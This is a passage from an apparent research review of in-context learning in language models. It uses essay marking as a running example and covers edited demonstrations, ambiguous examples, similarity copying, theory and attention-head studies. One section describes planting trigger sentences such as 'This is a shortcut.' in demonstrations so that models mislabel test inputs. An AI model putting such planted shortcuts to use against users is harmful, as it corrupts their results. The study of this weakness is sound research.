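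Editing half of the examples did little harm to any model. Editing all of them lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy to near chance, and 12 of the 15 models did worse with 32 edited, correctly labelled examples than with none. Seven of the 12 fell by more than a point, including Llama 3.1 8B by 32 points and Gemma 4 2B, a much newer model, by 17. The gap was tiny for some of the others, and the test set was small and easy. The zero-shot accuracies are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests 110 test sentences, so one point is about one sentence.

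The control shows that most of this harm didn't come from a shortage of usable examples. Neutral facts contain no sentiment, yet they barely lowered the scores of the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. When three quarters of the examples were replaced, Llama 2 7B scored 99.1% with neutral facts and 80.3% with edited reviews. Llama 2 13B is an exception, since neutral facts lowered its score slightly more than edited reviews did.

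The sentiment edits changed what each sentence meant, but Qiu and colleagues edited logic and arithmetic examples without changing the answers. The logic prompts had eight examples, each with a set of facts, a worked argument and an answer. The edits added irrelevant facts and shuffled the order but kept the argument the same. On the easiest problems this made almost no difference. On the hardest, with every example edited, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below the 53.0% it scored with no examples, and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%. The four Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models with 4 billion weights or more lost less than two points each. Two of them did slightly worse with the unedited examples than with none. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 87.3% with no examples and 85.9% with eight.

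The arithmetic test used 16 examples and only Llama 2 models. The edits added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there are. On the more complex problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models held steady. On the simple problems, the 70B model's accuracy fell by six points and the 13B model's did not fall, so size alone doesn't explain which models the irrelevant numbers affected.

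### Correct examples and useful examples

Qiu and colleagues separate two properties that are easy to confuse. An example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if its label follows from the task's true rule g:

yᵢ = g(xᵢ).

Its usefulness is the amount by which it reduces the model's errors:

usefulness of example i = R(D without i) − R(D).

Here D is the set of examples in the prompt, and R is the model's expected error rate on the kind of input it will judge. If a model gets 10% of new essays wrong without a certain example and 14% wrong with it, the example's usefulness is −4 percentage points, however accurate the score given in the example is.

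An example's correctness depends only on the example itself, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other examples in the prompt and the inputs that follow. The same example can therefore help with some inputs and hurt with others. Qiu and colleagues checked this by testing the same prompts on edited sentences. The experiment measures usefulness indirectly, because it replaces many examples at once instead of removing them one at a time.

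| Model, tested on edited sentences | No examples | Ordinary examples | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6% | 62.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 72.7% | 41.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7% | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |

The middle column shows perhaps the most surprising result in the paper. Ordinary, correctly labelled reviews made 11 of the 15 models worse at judging edited sentences than they were with no examples. Qwen 2.5 32B lost 42 points this way, although edited examples had not hurt it on ordinary sentences. The harm came from a mismatch between the examples and the test sentences, in either direction, so edited reviews aren't bad examples in themselves. When the examples matched the test sentences, 11 of the 15 models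 did better than with ordinary examples. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B still did better with no examples.

The last two rows don't fit the pattern, because the two smallest newer models got worse on edited sentences when the examples matched. Qwen 3.5 2B was right on 92.1% of ordinary sentences but only 15.8% of edited ones, which is what one would expect if the model relied on words like "wonderful" and ignored the "can't" before them. It is unclear why 32 correctly labelled examples would strengthen that tendency.

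### Imitation or reasonable inference?

Qiu and colleagues argue that a model uses its examples to infer the task, what sort of inputs to expect and which features of those inputs matter, and that a prompt full of edited reviews shifts the last two inferences. If so, the harm might come from the model drawing reasonable conclusions from an unrepresentative sample.

But expecting a certain kind of sentence shouldn't by itself change the answer. "This film is wonderful" is positive whether or not most reviews contain a negation. If the answer changes, the model must be applying a different rule. A prompt made up entirely of negated reviews allows this, because the examples fit both "judge the whole sentence" and "find the word of praise or blame and give the opposite label". The two rules give different labels for ordinary test sentences, which have no negation.

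A sensible learner would drop the opposite-label rule as soon as it saw ordinary examples that contradict it. That matches the results with half the examples edited, where accuracy barely changed. It doesn't match Llama 2 7B's fall to 80.3% when eight ordinary examples remained in the prompt, though most of the larger models were still close to perfect at that point. The inference account therefore fits large models reasonably well, while small ones seem to follow whatever is most common in the prompt.

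Position mattered too, which is hard to reconcile with sensible inference, since a rule fits a set of examples equally well in any order. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model gives its examples unequal weights, which add up to 1. The effect of the edits would then depend on the total weight m of the edited examples, not their number. If 16 of 32 examples are edited and all weigh the same, m is 0.5. If the four examples nearest the test sentence carry half the weight, the other 28 share the rest equally, and all four are among the 16 edited, m rises to about 0.71.

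With 28 examples edited, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% when the edited examples were at random positions and 58.1% when they came last, nearest the test sentence. Kossen and colleagues had also found that later examples had more influence. But with 24 examples edited, Llama 3.1 8B did worse when they came first (83.4%) than when they came last (97.1%). In several conditions, edited examples at the start also lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's score the most, and order hardly affected the largest models. Putting the most typical essay last is therefore not a reliable remedy.

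Another possible cause is that the model copies the label of an example that looks like the test sentence. In a variation of the experiment, the edited sentences were longer and resembled the originals less. These edited sentences did less harm when they made up a small proportion of the examples.

The two-rules problem affects anyone who chooses examples for marking. The harsh teacher might pick the essays that show the standard most clearly: a fluent one with no evidence, which gets a 2, and a badly spelled one full of evidence, which gets a 5. But if every example is of this kind, the set also fits the rule that fluent essays get low scores. Adding a few ordinary essays, including a fluent one with good evidence and a high score, would exclude that rule.

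### Examples that fit two rules at once

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built deliberately ambiguous prompts. In one, all the examples labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and all those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or topic. They tested the model on reviews where the two rules give different labels, such as favourable restaurant reviews, and counted how often it followed each rule, with 50% meaning no preference.

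Each prompt had 16 examples, and each test had 1,200 items. The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci (not instruction-tuned) and text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned).

Both models used sentiment over nearly every surface cue. When the alternative was the final punctuation mark, they used sentiment 98% and 99% of the time. When the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, davinci used the intended rule in only 32% of cases, compared with 66% for text-davinci-002. In the other cases, davinci used cues such as the source of the text or words shared between the sentences. When comments could be classified by toxicity or by the group they mentioned, neither model had a clear preference.

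Si and colleagues then tried to get the models to follow the other cue instead of sentiment. They tried describing the cue in an instruction, and they tried replacing half of the examples with ones that fit the cue and contradict sentiment. They also tried adding a reason to each example, such as that the review ends with an exclamation mark, so the answer is 1. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the intended cue instead of sentiment.

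| Cue to follow | Ambiguous examples only | Instruction added | Half the examples contradict sentiment | Reason added to each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Length | 1.4% | 18.9% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | about 15% | 2.0% | 49.5% |

The model switched easily to using topic, but not to using punctuation. When eight of the 16 examples contradicted the sentiment rule, it still went by sentiment 98% of the time. No rule based on sentiment fits all 16 examples, so task recognition overrode the evidence in the prompt. Davinci hardly responded to instructions, and its average use of the desired cue fell by 2.4 points when it was given an instruction.

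The last column is encouraging for marking, because reasons helped more than instructions or clarifying examples with the two cues that were hardest to convey, length and punctuation. A teacher's comment, such as "No evidence", works in a similar way by naming the feature that decided the score. But the reasons in this experiment came from fixed templates that always named the deciding feature, and teachers' comments are rarely so regular. Even with these reasons, text-davinci-002 followed the punctuation rule only half the time.

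### Planted shortcuts

The GPT-3 models mostly ignored surface cues in reviews, but smaller models can rely on them. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added a word or a sentence to the examples with one particular label. In a prompt with four examples, each favourable review might end with "This is a shortcut.", while the unfavourable ones do not. All four labels stay correct. The test then adds the same words to unfavourable reviews, so a model that relies on them wrongly labels those reviews "positive".

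The experiments covered two GPT-2 models and four OPT models with up to 13 billion weights. On one set of film reviews, a planted word lowered the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy from 63% to 22%, well below guessing. On SST-2, the planted sentence lowered OPT 13B's accuracy from 96% to 62%. Two controls support the conclusion that the shortcut caused the drops. Accuracy fell sharply only when the words were planted in both the examples and the test reviews. Planting them only in the examples changed accuracy by about six points at most, and planting them only in the test reviews changed it by less than four.

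Tang and colleagues report that larger models relied on shortcuts more, but the evidence is uneven. Averaged over the three review datasets, the smallest OPT model lost 10 points with the planted word and the largest lost 20, but the two sizes in between lost less than the smallest. With the planted sentence, every size lost 30 to 34 points. A link with size would be plausible, because the larger models in the label experiments also made more use of how inputs were paired with labels. A planted word is part of that pairing, so a model that learns readily from examples can also learn the wrong rule from them.

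As with Qiu and colleagues' edited reviews, the examples are consistent with the wrong rule, because the planted sentence predicts all four labels as well as sentiment does. People ignore the planted sentence because they know what reviews are for. Adding examples weakened the effect of such shortcuts in most models, but choosing the prompts that worked best on ordinary data did not. Shortcuts had the most effect at the end of a text and the least when their position varied.

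Tang and colleagues also tested writing style, which is a more realistic cue than an inserted sentence like "This is a shortcut." They rewrote the examples with one label in Biblical or Shakespearean English, and accuracy again dropped noticeably on test texts with the same style but the other label. In marking, if the weak essays in a prompt are also the chatty ones, the model may mark down a chatty essay with excellent evidence. Keywords can act as shortcuts in the same way.

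The results of the two 2023 papers conflict less than they seem to. Si and colleagues used far larger models, four times as many examples, and cues that occur naturally in reviews, while Tang and colleagues planted the same conspicuous text each time. Which rule a model follows depends on what it has already learned about the task and how noticeable the competing cue is.

### Similar words and similar meanings

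When a model copies the label of a similar example, the label it picks can depend on whether it compares words or meanings. If it is labelling "The soundtrack enriches the film" and matches words, it would copy the wrong label from "The soundtrack ruins the film", which has most of the same words. If it matches meanings, it would copy the right label from "The music adds a great deal", which has most of the same meaning.

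In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models match a sentence to examples by meaning or by wording. For each test sentence, the prompt contained a paraphrase that shared few of its words, a sentence that shared many of its words but had a different meaning, and a random sentence. Each type had its own meaningless label ("s", "l" or "b"), so the model's answer showed which one it had matched. The models ranged from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, and the texts covered sentiment, question types, emotions and hate speech.

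All the models chose the paraphrase's label most often, but they also chose the word-matching label much more often than the random one. Instruction-tuned versions favoured meaning more strongly. Since the labels were meaningless, the models could answer only by matching. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much models match when they could judge the sentence directly.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues put the test item into the prompt with a wrong label. On tasks the models recognised, such as sentiment and naming capitals, the wrong label lowered accuracy, but the models did not always copy it. Larger models were less likely to copy it than small ones and more likely to rely on what they had learned in training. On tasks the models did not recognise, such as sorting questions into types, they copied the label of the similar example outright, and larger models did so more.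 When the prompt for such a task contained no similar example, they tended to repeat the label of the first example.

An unusual marking standard resembles the unrecognised tasks. If a capable model cannot work out what a teacher wants, it may instead give each new essay the score of the most similar essay in the prompt. Its scores can agree fairly well with the teacher's if similar essays tend to deserve similar scores, but this method will fail when an essay resembles a marked one in every respect except the one the teacher is marking on.

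How much a model copies also depends on its training. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four open models on prompts that contained examples, mainly for translation. Models trained with random examples gradually lost the ability to benefit from a closely related one. Models trained with only the most similar examples available usually did worse on inputs with no close match and became more prone to copying irrelevant answers. Mixing related and unrelated examples in training largely avoided both problems.

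### Up to a hundred examples

Most of these experiments used 32 examples or fewer, and using more might reduce the effect of incidental wording. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested this with up to 100 examples on nine tasks and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE). The main results include 1.89 million predictions per model.

The tasks used strings of symbols so that the models' knowledge of language would be of little help. The models had to decide, for example, whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, whether one string is another written backwards, and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Another task was to calculate the balance left in a vending machine. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

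Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, peaking at 50 to 100, while the gaps between models and between prompt styles narrowed. De Wynter also replaced the words of the instructions with random ones. Accuracy with these nonsense prompts was low at first, sometimes zero, but with enough examples it came close to or matched accuracy with the sensible versions. Shuffling a fixed set of examples made little difference.

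A simplified version of de Wynter's formula shows why wording might matter less as examples accumulate. Leaving out the factor for the new input,

P(y | instruction, examples) ∝ P(y) × P(instruction | y) × P(example₁ | y) × … × P(exampleₖ | y).

The instruction contributes one factor however many examples there are. If every factor counted equally, the instruction would be one of six factors in a prompt with five examples, and one of 101 in a prompt with a hundred. An oddity in a single example would likewise count for less as more examples were added.

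Adding examples of the same kind can make accuracy less sensitive to the wording of a prompt, but it reinforces any pattern that all the examples share, because each example adds evidence for that pattern. A model whose accuracy barely changes when the prompt is reworded may therefore still depend on patterns in the examples that have nothing to do with the task.

De Wynter tested for this dependence by changing the probabilities in the random generator that produced the test strings. This made the strings less and less like those in the prompt, while the correct rule stayed the same. Accuracy fell on average as the difference grew. The decline was more than three times as steep for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples include worked steps, as for prompts with only examples, though it varied a great deal between tasks. Chain-of-thought prompts often worked best when the test strings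 resembled the examples, so the gain in accuracy came with a greater reliance on that resemblance. Mueller, Webson and colleagues used tasks that depend on sentence structure to test whether models infer the structure of a task or rely on superficial patterns. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*.

When every example in the prompt had a negative label, GPT-4o's average accuracy was as high as with the usual mixture, or higher, though it varied more. Examples with only one label can't show where the boundary between the labels lies, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the model learned the task from them. Some of the improvement from adding examples came from more answers being in the right format, since de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong, much as the scoring programs in Long and colleagues' experiments did.

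De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. Under the paper's strict definition, a learner must keep its errors low on inputs from any distribution, not just the one its examples came from. Pattern matching came close to meeting this standard, with a best average accuracy of 94%, but the best averages for reversed strings and for finding a way out of a maze were only 61% and 63%. De Wynter did not test models that reason at length before answering, but expects them to do better while remaining sensitive to changes in the input distribution.

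When a teacher puts a hundred marked essays in a prompt, where the essays come from matters more than how the instruction is worded. If they all answer one question and come from one class, and the weaker ones are nearly always short, more essays from that class add to the evidence that short essays deserve low scores. Ten essays from another class, where some of the best are short, would do more to correct this than another hundred from the first.

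## Theory and measurements inside models

Experiments that change a prompt show what a model's answers depend on, but they don't explain why a model can use examples at all. During pre-training, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which rarely looks like five marked essays in a row. Several theories try to explain how this training leads to in-context learning, and researchers have tested them on small models they trained themselves. Other researchers have measured what happens inside larger language models when a prompt contains examples.

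### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents have a consistent structure. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to go from a person's name to their nationality, then their occupation. A model predicts the next word better if it infers what kind of document it is processing, so pre-training rewards this ability, which the model can then use on a prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it infers that the lines pair names with nationalities and continues with "Polish".

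In a simplified form, their formula for the prediction is

P(answer | examples, new input) = Σ P(answer | task, new input) × P(task | examples).

The sum runs over all the tasks the model knows. The model doesn't have to settle on one of them. It averages their predictions, and each task counts in proportion to its probability given the examples. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example₁ | task) × … × P(exampleₖ | task).

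Suppose a model's training text contains only two ways of marking essays. Ordinary marking, which counts both evidence and spelling, makes up 90% of the marking, and evidence-only marking makes up the other 10%. The prompt contains three badly spelled essays full of evidence, each marked 5. If such an essay gets a 5 with probability 0.6 under evidence-only marking and 0.2 under ordinary marking, each example triples the odds that the marking is evidence-only.

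| Examples seen | Odds of evidence-only marking | Its probability | Probability that the next such essay gets a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 24% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 30% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 50% |

The last figure is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Three examples have doubled the chance of a 5, but only by shifting probability towards a standard the model had already learned. If the teacher used a third standard, more examples would only raise the probability of whichever of the two learned standards fitted better.

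### Style as evidence

The factor P(example | task) covers everything in the example, including the wording of the comment and the layout. According to an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, the inputs, the outputs, the format and the pairing of inputs with outputs are all evidence about the task. On this view, random labels often do little harm because they remove only the evidence from the pairing.

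The harsh teacher's tone can therefore affect the scores without any copying. Suppose a model's training data contains equal numbers of strict and generous markers, and the strict ones write curt comments three times as often. After three curt comments, the odds that the marker is strict are 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%, even if the scores in the examples fit both types equally well. The model then predicts low scores. If this teacher is curt but generous, those predictions will look like surface imitation, although they came from a reasonable guess that curt markers are usually strict.

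The calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the three comments as independent. Someone who has written one curt comment will probably write more, so the second and third add little. It is unclear how far large language models allow for this. Either way, a curt comment next to a high score would be useful in the prompt, because it is less likely to come from a strict marker.

### Tests on artificial text

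Prompts made of examples differ from the text a model was trained on. One example may end with "German" and the next begin with "Mahatma Gandhi", a sequence that rarely appears in a biography. Xie and colleagues treat these joins between examples as noise. They prove that, as examples accumulate, the model's predictions become as accurate as the task allows, provided that each example gives more evidence about the task than the joins give noise. Longer examples help because their inputs contain more evidence.

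The proof assumes that the task is one of those that generated the training text. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of artificial text from five hidden concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompt used concepts outside the five.

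The simple calculation above can't explain all the results. It leaves out the order of the examples, yet reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Larger models also made better use of examples without being better at predicting the training text. In one setting, going from 12 to 16 layers raised accuracy from 81% to 85%, although both models had the same prediction error on ordinary text.

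Real language models don't always fail on unfamiliar tasks either. The Stanford AI Lab explainer describes a test in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label things with deliberately wrong categories, such as "animals" for sports and "sports" for vegetables. The explainer suggests that a model can combine familiar parts, in this case the real categories and label swapping. By the same reasoning, a model might follow an unusual marking standard if it could build that standard from familiar ones.

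### A proof that examples identify tasks

The guarantee from Xie and colleagues holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved one for a finite number. They showed that a model can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate, with as high a probability as desired, and that the number of examples it needs grows only moderately as these demands become stricter. Their proof requires several assumptions:

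- With enough text, pre-training can reproduce the probabilities of the training text as closely as desired.
- Within any one task, the text before a line break and the text after it are roughly independent.
- Under every task, every possible next token has at least some minimum probability.
- Every task makes up at least some minimum share of the training text.
- The tasks differ enough from one another, and the right label is clearly more probable than its rivals.

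Under these assumptions, the probability of a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as examples are added. This still holds if the labels are flipped at random. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in this setting is "more about identifying the task than about learning it".

That conclusion partly follows from the requirement that tasks differ enough. Each label in the proof is a single token, which cannot make two tasks differ as much as the theorem requires. The inputs must therefore reveal the task, as they would if one task used film reviews and another used news reports. If two teachers mark the same essays by different standards, only the scores differ, so the theorem gives no guarantee that a model could tell the teachers apart, even with correct scores. Wies and colleagues also leave open what happens with tasks missing from the training text.

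### Functions that a model has never seen

A different line of research trains small transformers directly on prompts full of examples, using mathematical functions in place of text. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each input was a list of 20 numbers, and its label was a weighted sum of them:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

The researchers drew the coefficients w at random for each prompt, so a model had to work them out from the examples rather than recall a function from training. The best possible method is least squares, which finds the coefficients that fit the examples most closely. Wies and colleagues summarize this research as showing that transformers can discover efficient least-squares procedures, as well as ways to learn decision trees and small neural networks from examples.

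This is task learning in a strong sense, but Wies and colleagues point out that these transformers, unlike language models, were trained on prompts with examples, and so were trained directly to learn from examples. The results show that a transformer can work as a general learner, but not that pre-training on ordinary text will make it one.

The regression task also shows the limit on what a few examples can convey. Without noise, 20 examples are normally enough to determine 20 coefficients. With only five, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, and least squares needs an extra rule to choose one, such as preferring the smallest coefficients. Similarly, if a teacher weighed 20 features of an essay, five marked essays would leave most of the weighting undetermined, even for a perfect learner. The model would have to fill the gaps with prior assumptions about marking. In practice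 the gaps would be larger, because teachers' scores are less consistent than a formula.

### Recalling known tasks or generalising to new ones

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied what determines whether a model becomes a general learner. They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks, D, and compared them with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every prompt comes from one of the D training tasks. The generalising predictor allows for any task in the wider range that the researchers sampled from. Both use Bayes' rule and differ only in which tasks they consider possible.

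In one of the paper's three settings, each task is an urn of coloured balls, and the model predicts the colour of the next ball from those already drawn. Suppose half of the training urns were 80% red and the other half 20% red, and a new urn is 60% red.

| Balls drawn from the new urn | Memorising predictor's chance of red | Generalising predictor's chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 6 are red | 76% | 58% |
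| 100, of which 60 are red | 80% | 60% |

The memorising predictor's estimate gets further from the truth as more balls are drawn, because it assigns more probability to the 80% urn. A model that only recalled familiar types of marker would make the same error with an unusual teacher. Given a hundred essays marked by that teacher, it would mark more like the most similar familiar type, but no more like the teacher.

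Wurgaft and colleagues describe a trained transformer as a mixture of the two predictors. The share of the memorising predictor is σ(η), where σ converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much more accurate the memorising predictor is on the training tasks, and the term with ΔK penalises it for being more complex, since it has to store every task. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the trained models. When η is 0, the two predictors have equal shares, and when η is 2, the memorising predictor has 88%.

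The penalty for memorising grows with the number of training tasks, so a model trained on few tasks soon memorises, while one trained on many can go on generalising for a very long time. With an intermediate number, the model first generalises and later switches to memorising, because the advantage of memorising on the training tasks keeps growing during training while the penalty stays the same. Wider networks memorised more readily. With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, with an average R² of 0.97 in the regression setting (1 would be perfect). However, the main tests used prompts from the training tasks, and the settings were chosen so that two predictors could explain nearly all of the behaviour.

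Generalisation depends on which tasks a model is trained on as well as how many. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, a simple network trained on four regression tasks generalised almost perfectly to new ones and had not begun to memorise after a billion training samples. The researchers chose four tasks that were evenly spread in every direction. They argue that generalising is an unfinished form of memorising, because a network first learns the simple statistics of its training tasks, such as their average and spread, and only later the details that identify each one. When they removed some of those details from a set of 256 tasks, a transformer kept generalising throughout training.

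If something similar holds for text, a model's ability to adopt a new marking standard would depend on the variety of standards in its training text, not just the amount of marking. Nobody can list the tasks in that text, so the formula doesn't apply directly. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) examined real language models, the Pythia family, at different stages of training. They concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

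### Separate components for recognition and learning

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Some of these additions come from attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a list of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, and the best match becomes the most probable next word. Because the hidden state is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head raises or lowers the match with a particular word.

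In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, researchers used this to give every head two scores:

- **Recognition score** = the size of the part of the head's output that bears on the permitted labels.
- **Learning score** = (push towards the correct label − average push towards the wrong labels) / recognition score.

Suppose a head's output has only three numbers, which count towards "positive", "negative" and everything else. A head that outputs (3, 3, 0) has a recognition score of 4.2 and a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. If "positive" is correct, a head that outputs (1, −1, 5) has a score of 1.4 on both measures.

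The researchers then removed the top 3% of heads of each type from Llama 3 8B, using prompts with eight examples from seven classification datasets. Without the top recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, so accuracy fell sharply. Without the top learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still permitted labels. The recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied. Many recognition heads were also induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

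"Recognition" here means only finding the permitted labels, which is narrower than its meaning in the behavioural studies. The learning score counts any push towards the correct label, even if it comes from the model's existing knowledge of what praise looks like. Two further tests suggest that the learning heads do use the examples. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, removing these heads made little difference. When they used abstract labels such as "0" and "1", removing the heads did as much damage as before. The link between reviews and abstract labels must have come largely from the prompt, even if the model judged the reviews by what it already knew.

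The researchers also tried adding the heads' outputs instead of removing them. They recorded the outputs on few-shot prompts, summed them and inserted the sum into the model while it processed a zero-shot prompt. On classification tasks, adding the outputs of recognition heads raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while adding those of learning heads helped less. This agrees with Long and colleagues' finding about scoring that much of the benefit of examples comes from getting the model to answer with the right words.

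The result was different when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed list of permitted answers. Here the outputs of learning heads helped much more than those of recognition heads. Results from fixed labels may therefore be a poor guide to prompts that ask for written comments. However, a language model graded the reviews from 0 to 10 only on whether they had the requested sentiment and were coherent, so a review could get full marks without any sound judgement of a film. The example reviews were also written by a GPT model.

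Finding a head that affects which label the model chooses isn't evidence that the model follows a marking standard either. Suppose removing one head stopped a model from giving low marks to essays that lack evidence. The head might respond to the missing evidence or to a shortcut such as the essay's length. Its learning score would be high in both cases, because the score measures only how strongly the head pushes the model towards the correct label.

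### Competition during pre-training

If recognition and learning rely on different components, gains in one might weaken the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, looked for this in copies of language models saved at different points in pre-training. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels, as Pan and colleagues had done. They counted competition whenever one accuracy rose and the other fell between two saved copies, each by more than one percentage point. They defined its intensity as the loss divided by the gain, so a four-point rise in recognition with a two-point fall in learning scores 0.5.

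All the models examined showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half of the time. Two unrelated quantities that fluctuate at random also move in opposite directions about half of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. It is more informative that models with more intense competition tended to be worse at in-context learning at the end of pre-training (correlation −0.591). However, this comparison covers only a few models, two of which did not fit the trend, and the models also differed in many other ways. Within the Pythia family, where the models differ mainly in size, larger ones generally had less intense competition.

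Wang and colleagues also combined the predictions of two saved copies, the one best at recognition and the one best at learning. Two small models combined this way did better than a single model more than twice their total size. So the final version of a model is not necessarily the one that uses examples best.

### Copying one example or combining several

A model can also use the pairing of inputs and labels in more than one way. It can copy the answer from the most similar example, or it can combine what several examples show. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which these give different answers. Each prompt introduces a small made-up language in which word endings express meanings:

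- "Big" adds -or and "small" adds -il.
- "One" adds -um and "many" adds -nak.
- "Big one zud" is therefore *zud-or-um*, and "small many vok" is *vok-il-nak*.

The examples in the prompt show words with invented endings, and the model has to produce a combination that isn't among them, such as "big many wug". Combining the endings correctly gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying them from the example "big one zud" gives *wug-or-um*. The endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have learned the answer in training.

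The researchers tested 17 models, and the table shows some of them. The first column of figures is the probability the model assigned to the copied answer, as a share of the total it assigned to the copied and correct answers.

| Model | Share for the copied answer | Correct answer ranked first of four | Correct answer written without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86% | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia 12B | 80% | 7% | 3% |
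| OLMo 2 1B | 58% | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 9% | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one and three were in between. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia 12B mostly copied and the much smaller Qwen 3 1.7B did not. Multiple-choice tests can overstate how often a model will write the correct answer unaided. OLMo 2 7B usually ranked the correct answer first but wrote it unaided less than a third of the time (last two columns).

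Yang and colleagues blocked access to particular words while the models were answering, to find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer. Pythia 2.8B normally gave the copied answer about eight times the probability of the correct one. Without access to the ending of the most similar example, it gave the correct answer about 13 times the probability of the copied one. Qwen 3 8B depended most on the word "many" in the question, and without access to it, the model gave the copied answer a higher probability than the correct one.

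In saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, these abilities developed in stages. The question began to influence the model more than the most similar example did after 336 to 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy on the four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model took about 3.6 trillion to reach the point of writing the correct form unaided on 15% of prompts. A model can therefore use the right part of the prompt long before its answers improve.

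Further training could speed this up, but the benefits were narrow. Yang and colleagues continued to train a small model on text that included 3% similar made-up languages, and it went from almost never writing the correct form to almost always doing so. Larger models trained on the same kind of material did not improve overall on other tasks that involve combining rules. Exercises based on real documents, in which the model had to apply a definition given in the text, raised accuracy with made-up labels by up to 17.6 points on datasets the model had not seen, but did not help with the made-up languages. Weakening the heads that favoured copying didn't produce correct answers either, because a model that stops copying still has to work out the right answer.

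Marking can call for the same kind of combination. Suppose a prompt contains a well-spelled essay with good evidence that got a 5, and two essays with poor evidence, one well spelled and one badly spelled, that both got a 2. These suggest that evidence matters and spelling doesn't, so a badly spelled essay with good evidence should get a 5. A model that copies from the badly spelled example will give it a 2. Qwen 3 8B's near-perfect score shows that even a fairly small model can avoid this kind of mistake when the rules are exact. But items in the made-up languages are explicitly labelled "big" or "many", whereas an essay's evidence isn't labelled good or bad. The model has to judge the evidence first, and it will probably rely on the idea of good evidence it acquired in training, which may differ from the teacher's.

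## Studies of marking with graded examples

Several teams have tested graded examples on real marking, using school answers, university exams, journal articles and peer reviews. Most compared a model's scores with human scores. Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, also had a model write the marking rules it would apply. If graded answers convey a standard, a model that has read some should write rules closer to the human markers' rules.

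### Marking rules written by a model

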